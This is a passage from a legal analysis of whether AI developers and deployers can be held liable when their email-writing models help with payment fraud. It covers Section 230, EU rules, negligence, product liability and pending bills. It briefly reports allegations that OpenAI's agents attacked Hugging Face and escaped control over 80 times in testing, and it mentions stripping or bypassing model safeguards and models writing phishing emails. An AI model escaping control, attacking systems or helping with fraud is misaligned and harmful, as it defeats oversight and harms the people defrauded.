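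Variant C is hardest when the deployer received a credible report and did nothing. The *Cox* majority's rule would protect the deployer, but Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not if one person plainly controlled the account and was using it for little except fraud. A state court could reasonably find actual knowledge and substantial assistance, provided the report arrived before the assistant wrote the email to the firm.

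In variant D the developer is in much the same position as Sony was with the Betamax, because it released a product with many lawful uses and has no further contact with the people who run it. Someone who removes the safeguards and publishes the altered model is at greater risk, but novelists and security researchers also use such models, so the removal alone does not prove that the model is "adapted" for fraud. An advertisement offering the altered model for sending false invoices would be strong evidence. If the fraudster personally removed the safeguards to defraud firms, section 7 covers the adaptation, and only the fraudster is guilty of it.

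## Whether the law on online platforms protects AI companies

In the United States, a victim who can prove that an AI company knowingly helped a fraud may still lose if the company has immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites immunity from claims over what their users post. The law is unsettled on whether this immunity also covers text that a language model writes at a user's request.

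Section 230's protection doesn't depend on how careful the company was. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though the claimant had told the company about the false posts. If Section 230 covered email assistants, the deployer in variant C, where one account produces 4,000 emails, could ignore a bank's report about the account and still defeat the firm's claim.

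### What a company must show

Under Section 230(c)(1), nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. A defendant has to establish three things:

- **It provides or uses an interactive computer service.** The definition, in the Wyoming Legislature's *47 USCS § 230*, covers any service, system or software provider that gives multiple users access to a server. An online email assistant almost certainly qualifies.
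- **The claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.** This is doubtful for an email assistant, which hands a draft to its own customer and publishes nothing. A victim could say that the claim concerns the sale of a service to a known fraudster. The company would answer that only the words did any harm.
- **Someone else provided the information.** A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", according to the text in the National Security Archive's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*. Two parties can both be responsible for the same text, so a company that helped to create it may lose its protection even if the user created most of it.

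Because the company has the burden of proof, a victim can get past an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defence in dispute. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further and ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon criticise that ruling in *Section 230* because they see the law's main value as ending bad cases early. An AI company may therefore face years of legal costs even in a case it eventually wins.

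Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors could charge a company that knowingly joined in a wire fraud, whoever wrote the emails. No similar exception covers state prosecutions or most civil claims, and courts have also considered the Section 230 defence in civil cases brought by the FTC. Another exception covers intellectual property. In the Ninth Circuit it applies to established federal rights such as trademarks, so it might help the impersonated supplier but not the firm.

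### The material contribution test

Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content, and so loses its protection, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, explains that the site had done this by requiring users to choose answers from a drop-down menu. The site kept its protection for a comments box in which users wrote what they liked. Roommates.com won the case in 2012, when the court decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

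The 2008 opinion includes an example relevant to writing tools. A website that corrects a user's spelling keeps its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a work of art, because the edit creates the libel.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in one line, to tell a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the assistant writes the email. The claim is false, and it came from the user. If the assistant added only a greeting, good grammar and a polite ending, the AI company could have written nearly every word without contributing to what makes the email unlawful. But if the assistant also invented a reason for the change, such as an audit at the old bank, that second false statement makes the first more believable. A court could well call that a material contribution. The company's protection could therefore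 vary from one email to the next, depending on what the assistant made up.

### Co-author or processor

Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the best-known version of the co-author argument at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. He suggested that an AI model generating poetry or polemics does more than select or digest other people's content, and that Section 230 does not protect the result. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. According to the Daily Journal, courts have greatly extended the law since 1996, but the disputed speech in those cases came from third parties.

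Jess Miers, an internet lawyer, argued in 2023 that Section 230 does protect AI companies. In her view, a model produces nothing until a user asks, and its output depends on the user's request, much as a search engine's suggestions do. The statute partly supports this view, since its definition of a protected software provider covers providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts will probably keep extending Section 230 as far as they can.

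The processor argument is convincing when a user pastes in a finished letter and asks for a Spanish version. It is much weaker when the user types one line and receives six sentences, because most of the information in them is new. The co-author argument can also go too far. If any contribution "in part" were enough, a website would lose its protection by running a spellchecker, so the material contribution test looks at what the company contributed to the wrongdoing, not how many words it wrote.

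Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the matter with a bill that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill went no further.

### Few rulings on chatbots

AI companies have given courts little opportunity to decide whether Section 230 protects them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary principles of fault and damages. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. OpenAI had chosen not to raise Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that a company might make this choice because it has no need to risk a bad precedent if it can win on other grounds.

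Claimants avoid the issue too, by suing over a product's design rather than its words. Courts may have to decide it in the lawsuits over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In March 2026 three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified the case as a possible test of Section 230. A separate class action over Grok's images was continuing in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. No court appears to have held that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own text.

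### Scam advertisements on Facebook

The fraud cases most similar to misuse of AI writing tools concern advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers impersonated a well-known businessman, Andrew Forrest, in advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments. A federal court in California let his claim proceed because he alleged that Meta's tools helped determine what the advertisements looked like. The court treated whether those tools contributed to the fraud as a question of fact.

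The Ninth Circuit took a different approach in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), asking where each alleged duty came from. The claimants had bought goods through scam advertisements and sued Meta for failing to act against those advertisements. Section 230 did not bar the claims based on Meta's contract with its users, because a company that makes a promise can be held to it. Claims that depended on Meta's role as a publisher remained barred. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, Goldman (2025) reports that the trial court later let a claim of bad faith go ahead, and fears that Section 230 may never recover. The decision offers little to the firm in the example case, which has no contract with the deployer.

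*Bouck v. Meta*, which Judge Richard Seeborg issued on 24 March 2026, is the ruling that bears most directly on writing tools. The claimants had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking advertisements for investment groups. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tools, including a generative AI tool that writes advertising text, and had run at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring a Bank of America strategist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

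Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed, citing an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool added lines about escaping a life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Seeborg observed that the journalist had not written those lines and that "it was all Meta". If the claimants could prove that the tool had done the same for the scammers, Meta would lose its protection.

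On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in a companion case, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Financial professionals complained that scammers had used their names and faces to promote shares, and they accused Meta of spreading the advertisements, not of helping to write them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protects tools that distribute other people's content without regard to what it says. An email service that delivers a false invoice therefore has a good defence, but an email assistant does the kind of work at issue in *Bouck*.

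*Bouck* also bears on what an AI company knows. Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg rejected this excuse because Meta had chosen to use software, and he thought Meta might have acquired knowledge as soon as a scammer asked its tool for such an advertisement. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this treats a general awareness of fraud as knowledge of a particular one, and penalises a company for having automated review instead of none. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, similarly complains that the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. Both criticisms are fair. Seeborg's reasoning is easiest to defend for advertisements that he called "facially ridiculous", and harder to defend for a message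 that looks legitimate, such as a polite notice of new bank details.

The claimants still lost, because on 11 June Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 statute that bars many class actions under state law over false statements about securities. Their argument that Meta had made the false statements itself got them past Section 230, but it also brought the case under that statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. The statute wouldn't block a claim over a false invoice, which has nothing to do with securities. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's reading of unproven allegations, and it doesn't bind other courts.

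### Section 230 in the example case

Section 230 matters least in variant A, where the request looks innocent. The deployer has its best argument for protection there, since the user supplied the false bank details, but it would rarely need that protection because it did nothing wrong.

In variant B, the user tells the assistant about the fraud and the assistant writes the deceptive text. A court that followed *Bouck* would probably refuse protection. It might also find that the deployer knew of the fraud even though no employee had read the request. That finding would remove the main weakness in a claim that the deployer aided the fraud.

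The outcome in Variant C is less certain. If the 4,000 emails differ only in names and account numbers that the user typed, the deployer can argue that it contributed nothing unlawful, and under *Zeran* a warning from a bank would not remove its protection. The firm's better reply is that writing a text for a customer is not publishing. A deployer that rents its model might also argue that the text came from the developer, who is "another" content provider. That argument is weaker if the deployer wrote the instructions the model follows.

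For variant D, a developer that publishes an open-weight model does not give the fraudster access to a server when the model runs on a private computer, so the developer may not be providing an interactive computer service. A website that hosts an altered model for download does provide one, and someone else uploaded the files, so Section 230 probably protects the website.

### The European exemption for hosting

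Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it unless the company knows it is illegal. In a claim for damages, the company can also lose this exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A company that learns of illegal content keeps the exemption if it promptly removes the content or blocks access to it. In making protection depend on what the company knows, Article 6 is much closer to the knowledge standards for aiding a fraud than to Section 230.

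The exemption fits generated text badly because it covers information "provided by" the user, whereas the user of an email assistant provides a request and receives a text. The recitals, which courts use to interpret the Act, exclude a company whose active role gives it knowledge of or control over the information. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held under an earlier version of the rule that a marketplace lost the exemption for particular offers if it had helped to optimise their presentation, and a writing assistant's main function is similarly to improve a user's message.

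Article 6 might still cover documents that users upload and the assistant only stores. Losing the exemption would not automatically make the company liable, because national law decides whether there is a claim. British regulations from 2002 contain a similar hosting exemption.

### The free speech defence

An AI company may also argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. In *Section 230*, a report for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) say the First Amendment would probably protect online companies less than Section 230 does.

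In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's maker after her teenage son killed himself following months of conversations with the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

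Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* asks whether features that add to users' content could lose both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection. That would be harsh on a company whose tool people use to write honest opinions, but it matters less when the tool is used to write false invoices, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

### The immunity proposed by the White House

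The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that states should not penalise developers for other people's misconduct and that Congress should stop states from regulating AI development. The law firm Proskauer describes the limit on penalties as something like a liability shield, but distinguishes it from Section 230 because it would limit state penalties regardless of who published the content.

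Section 230 does not protect a company that wrote the unlawful part of a text, but the proposal would protect the developer of a writing tool even if its model wrote the whole email.

| | Section 230 | Article 6 of the Digital Services Act | White House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Not law |
| Who could use it | Providers and users of online services | Companies that store users' information | AI developers |
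| Does it matter who wrote the text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does knowledge of the fraud end it? | No | Yes, unless the company acts promptly | Not stated |
| Main effect | Bars most civil claims and state prosecutions over others' content | Bars liability, but not court orders to stop | Bars state penalties for others' misconduct |

The recommendations do not define "developer". If the word means only the company that trained the model, the deployer of an email assistant would get no protection. It is unclear what counts as a penalty. WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the proposal as barring liability, which would include damages. Alston & Bird, another law firm, also finds the proposal's intended reach unclear.

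The exception for fraud prevention would preserve the states' "traditional police powers" to enforce general laws against both developers and users. A state could probably still act against a developer that advertised its model for false invoices, because that is the developer's own misconduct. It is harder to say whether a state could act against a developer that kept supplying a customer after a warning. The state would argue that it was enforcing its ordinary consumer protection law, and the developer would argue that it was being punished for the customer's crime. The exception refers to enforcement by states and does not mention private lawsuits, so a victim could not safely rely on it. Congress should state whether victims can still sue for damages. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would by contrast give people a federal right to sue developers.

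### The proposed freeze on state AI laws

The draft Great American AI Act includes a temporary version of the White House's limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill's limits would last three years, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that they would apply to state laws on AI development.

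The firm's claim would probably survive the freeze because it rests on general fraud or negligence law, not on a law about AI development. The freeze would be more likely to block a state law that required developers to test their models for use in fraud. It could therefore prevent a state from creating a duty to act, and claims for aiding a fraud are difficult without one.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The White House framework remains a set of recommendations, and the draft's sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress, because pending bills lapse when the current one ends in January. The privacy organisation EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), which would leave the decision to Congress. Democrats will control both chambers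 from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. In the meantime, states can still sue AI companies, as eight attorneys general did in October with a suit against OpenAI.

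## Suing the developer for negligence or a defective product

If no immunity applies, the firm in the example case still needs a legal ground for suing the developer. It can rarely prove that the developer knowingly helped the fraudster, because a company that supplies its model to other businesses usually knows little about their customers. Negligence and product liability do not require the developer to have known about the fraud. A negligence claim would allege that the developer took too little care over its safeguards, and a product claim would allege that the model was defective. Courts developed both mainly for physical injuries, and neither fits well when a firm has lost 60,000 to a criminal.

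### Arguments over developer liability

Heiding and Lermen, who sent AI-written phishing emails to older volunteers, want governments to consider requiring AI companies to detect and disrupt misuse, possibly with civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, but Heiding and Lermen object that such voluntary work varies between companies and can't be enforced. They expect liability to encourage investment in safety and give victims a way to recover their money. The developer is also well placed to reduce misuse, because when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, products built on that model inherit those refusals.

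Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers over public harm and systemic risks. Krook focuses mainly on AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime, sometimes without any human intending it. It may then be hard to hold anyone responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. This gap doesn't arise with a false invoice, because the fraudster intended the crime. But the fraudster often can't pay, which is a reason to compensate the victim but not to punish the developer.

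Critics, including the current FTC and the White House, object to penalising the maker of a useful tool for a crime someone else commits with it. Their objection is most persuasive against liability without fault, which would make even the most careful developer pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing, but courts have to decide how much care is enough for a technology that changes every few months.

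### A duty to a stranger

To win a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law gives damages. Courts readily find a duty when someone's conduct puts other people at risk of physical injury. They are much more reluctant when the defendant only failed to stop a third person from causing harm, or when the claimant lost only money, and both are true of the firm's claim.

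Claims against banks are the closest comparison. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia* (2002), a US appeals court ruled that a fraudster's bank owed no duty of care to the victim, who was not its customer. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays* (2006), the British customs authority had notified Barclays of court orders freezing two companies' accounts, but the bank let the companies move the money anyway. The House of Lords held that Barclays owed the authority no duty of care. An AI developer normally has no control over the money and no specific warning, whereas Barclays had both.

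US courts make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A victim could argue that a developer owes a similar duty when a user tells its chatbot about a planned crime. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the court rejects that defence, the ruling may not help fraud victims much, because the case is about a death.

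The firm is little better off under English law, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects developers to be liable for a criminal's misuse of their tools only in unusual cases.

### What counts as careless

Reasonable care does not require perfect safeguards. A claimant would usually begin with what comparable companies do, and Heiding and Lermen's test of six models offers such evidence. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 were the least likely to help with phishing, and the four more compliant models came from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. A claimant could argue that since two companies trained more cautious models, the others could have too. One Meta model wrote a scam email aimed at older people even though the request openly stated the purpose, as in variant B.

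This would be weak evidence in court. The researchers made only ten requests of each type to each model and used another AI model to judge the answers. One type of request did not state a criminal purpose, so complying with it may have been reasonable. The models also date from 2025, and a court would have to consider the version the fraudster used.

A developer cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors' safeguards are just as poor, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied them at the time.

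The developer's internal tests may be the best evidence. If they showed before release that the model regularly wrote scam emails for users who said they were committing fraud, and the developer could have fixed this cheaply, releasing the model unchanged would look careless. It can also count against a company if it broke its own safety policies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its internal policies when it tested models with advanced hacking abilities.

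Using test results in this way could discourage companies from testing. Courts can reduce that risk by also treating a failure to test as careless, and by giving companies credit for problems they found and fixed.

In variant A, where the request looks innocent, the developer was not careless. In variant B, a single failure proves little, but a high failure rate that the developer knew about could prove a breach. In variant C, if nobody noticed the account, the deployer is more likely to be at fault than the developer, because the developer may not be able to tell the deployer's customers apart.

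### The fraudster's crime as an intervening cause

Even a careless developer can argue that the fraudster's deliberate crime broke the chain of legal causation between the carelessness and the loss. Courts have long been unwilling to hold one person responsible for another's free and deliberate act.

The main exception applies when the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime that occurred. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the risk of theft was what made leaving the door unlocked careless. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US common law, contains a similar rule.

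The exception suits safeguards against fraud well, because they exist to stop people from using the model to deceive others. A developer with a duty to maintain them could hardly call fraud an unexpected interruption. The main obstacle is proving that duty, because the developer has no relationship with the firm, whereas the decorator had a contract with the householder.

Foreseeing crime in general does not create that duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that careless marketing by manufacturers had allowed guns to reach criminals. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty, partly because too many people stood between a manufacturer and a shooting. In England, *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) likewise limits liability for a third party's wrongdoing to exceptional cases, including those where the defendant had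 control over the wrongdoer or created a danger that others might foreseeably set off. A developer that runs the model itself has some control over a user's access, so it could owe victims a duty if it had been told that an account was being used for fraud and did nothing.

### Loss of money alone

Payment fraud causes pure economic loss, meaning the victim loses money without personal injury or property damage. Common-law courts usually refuse damages for such losses in negligence because the financial consequences of one mistake can spread almost without limit. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company.

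This reasoning applies less well to payment fraud. The stolen money can't exceed what the victims paid, and the fraudster chose each victim as a target, whereas the businesses in the gas leak lost income because their customers had left. A developer could still face a very large number of claims, because a popular model has millions of users and potential victims all over the world.

English law makes an exception when the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) applied it to careless statements that the claimant relied on. The firm relied on the email, but it believed the supplier had written it, and the developer had promised the firm nothing. California courts allow recovery where there is a "special relationship", which depends on factors such as how foreseeable the loss was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct and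 how blameworthy that conduct was. The firm's claim would be strongest if someone had warned the developer that a particular user was targeting the firm.

The result may be different outside the common law. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it and has no general exclusion for purely financial loss. German law normally excludes such loss in negligence but allows a claim if the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant. The firm would still have to prove fault and causation in either country.

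### Whether software or text is a product

In a product liability claim, the firm may not have to prove that the developer was careless, but it must first show that it is suing over a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were ideas, not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

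In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge drew a similar distinction. The judge let the mother of a teenager who died by suicide bring product claims over defects in the chatbot app, but not over the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The firm should therefore base its claim on a missing or faulty safeguard, because the developer could answer a complaint about the text alone by arguing that a polite letter is not a defective product.

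Even then, the firm's loss is purely economic, which remains an obstacle. US product liability law generally compensates for injury and damage to property other than the product itself, not for money lost to fraud. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, injury and damage to private property, so it would not help the firm even if the Law Commission recommended extending it to software.

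### Safer designs, warnings and bypassed safeguards

In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In variant B, the firm could point to a competitor's model that refuses users who announce a fraud. It would also need to show that the change would not have made the model much less useful to honest customers. In variant A, the firm could not identify such a design, because a model that writes genuine notices of new bank details will also write false ones when the requests are identical.

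A claim for failure to warn is unlikely to succeed. The fraudster already knows that a false invoice is fraud, so a warning in the product would change nothing. The defrauded firm might have benefited from a warning, but it never used the product, and a general notice that AI can write convincing emails would probably not have changed how it checked payments.

Manufacturers are often not liable for products that someone has substantially altered. Retraining a model to stop it refusing requests alters it. Rewording a request to get past the model's safeguards leaves the model unchanged, so a court would more naturally treat this as misuse, and the developer must expect some of it because attempts are so common. Krook would create separate offences for people who knowingly bypass safeguards. These offences would punish those people but would not by themselves excuse a developer whose safeguards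 were too easy to bypass.

New York's cases on machines with altered or removed safety guards show how hard it can be to decide when the manufacturer is liable. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the resulting injury. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a manufacturer had deliberately made a forklift's protective guard removable, and the same court let a jury decide whether that made the forklift defective. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that the manufacturer of a meat grinder may have to warn about the danger of removing its guard, even if the removal defeats a design-defect claim.

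### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would remove some of these obstacles. It would treat AI systems, including software applications, as products. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so money lost to fraud would count.

Section 101 would make a developer liable on four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design. The claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".
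- The developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings. It would not be liable for failing to warn about a risk that is obvious to an ordinary user.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Liability on this ground is strict, and the developer must pay even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

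All four grounds in the bill also require proof that the failure or defect was a "proximate cause" of the harm. Courts would therefore still have to decide whether a fraudster's crime breaks the causal link, although the fourth ground's reference to foreseeable misuse would help a victim.

Section 102 concerns deployers, the bill's term for anyone who operates an AI system for personal or commercial use or for others, including both the company that sells an email assistant and the fraudster who uses it. A deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system is liable like a developer. This would clearly cover the fraudster, but the firm can already sue the fraudster without this section.

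The company behind the email assistant, as the deployer, would not be liable merely for licensing someone else's model. Under section 302, a court must dismiss the company from the case if the model's developer is a party and can pay, unless section 102 also makes the company liable. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company can be liable in its place and then seek repayment from the developer. The company may also count as a developer because it designs and codes an application, and it would then be liable for flaws in its own product.

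Neither company could use contract terms to limit its liability unreasonably. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier, and states could keep stronger protections.

But the bill may not help the firm in the example case. Section 301 lets the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, and allows damages "on behalf of individuals". Businesses appear in the headings of sections 101 and 102 and in the definition of a "person", but not in the list of who may sue. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Durbin and Hawley), contains the same list. A sole trader who paid a false invoice could sue, but an incorporated firm with four employees might not be able to. Congress could fix this by adding businesses to section 301.

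The sponsors introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It is not law and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 4 expressly includes software among products, a point US courts still dispute. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component of another company's product. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as a criminal's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

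Despite this, the directive would not cover the firm's loss. Article 6 limits compensation to:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Money sent to a fraudster is none of these. A recital confirms that pure economic loss alone does not lead to liability under the directive. The firm's claim would also fail because Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons. A romance scam victim who developed a medically recognised depression could claim for that injury if a defect in the product had caused it, but not for the stolen savings.

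The directive leaves other claims under national law in place. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The withdrawn proposal would have given fraud victims only limited help. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include an email assistant. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output, but in a fraud case it is usually harder to show that the output caused the payment. A recital also excluded harm from a human decision for which the AI had only supplied information or advice, and a developer could have argued that sending a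 false invoice was such a decision.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have already sued under existing law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits in October, and California followed in November. The suits test several of the claims that a fraud victim might bring, but they concern different harms.

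| State | Date filed | Main claims | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | In state court; Florida has asked for a temporary injunction |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | Mainly deceptive claims about safety | Complaints filed in each state's courts |
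| California | 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Complaint filed in San Francisco |

The most relevant suit is Florida's, which has ten counts. Two are for negligence and two are for product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* identifies the product claims as strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn. A decision on them could show whether a Florida court regards ChatGPT as a product.

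By July the case was before a federal judge, and Florida wanted it back in state court, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the judge returned it in September. Later that month Florida asked for an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

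The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and harm to children among the examples. The financial harm among them is bad tax advice. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

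California's suit against OpenAI, described in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), concerns the company's own experiments. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

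Published accounts of these suits mention no allegation that a user defrauded someone with ChatGPT's help. Florida accuses OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, but that count alleges fraud by the company, not by a user. The closest parallel to a fraudster's misuse is the allegation in Florida's complaint that ChatGPT helped people plan violent crimes. A court that accepted it would have to explain when a developer is responsible for a user's crime. Even so, the suits would set no direct precedent for the firm's 60,000, because a state enforcing its consumer protection law does not face every limit on a private negligence claim.

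Florida's attorney general is also seeking a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. For fraud victims, much would depend on the meaning of "participate". If it included writing any text that a criminal later used, a developer would be liable even in variant A. A narrower rule could cover only companies that had ignored a warning or a known failure of their safeguards.

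### Releasing a model that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. In variant D, the firm can therefore sue only over what the developer did before release, including the decision to release the model.

Supporters of liability can argue that this makes care before release more important. The developer knows that some people will remove the safeguards, and the UK tests found that models without them gave criminals much more ready-to-use help. A company that gives up all later control should not be better off in court than one that keeps control and makes mistakes. On this view, a developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and delay or withhold release if the danger is serious.

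The opposing argument is that open models also benefit researchers, small businesses and people who want to keep their data on their own computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. For ordinary fraudulent letters that added risk is probably small, because templates and other models are easy to find. A developer liable for every later misuse might stop releasing its models, while fraudsters kept using the copies they already had.

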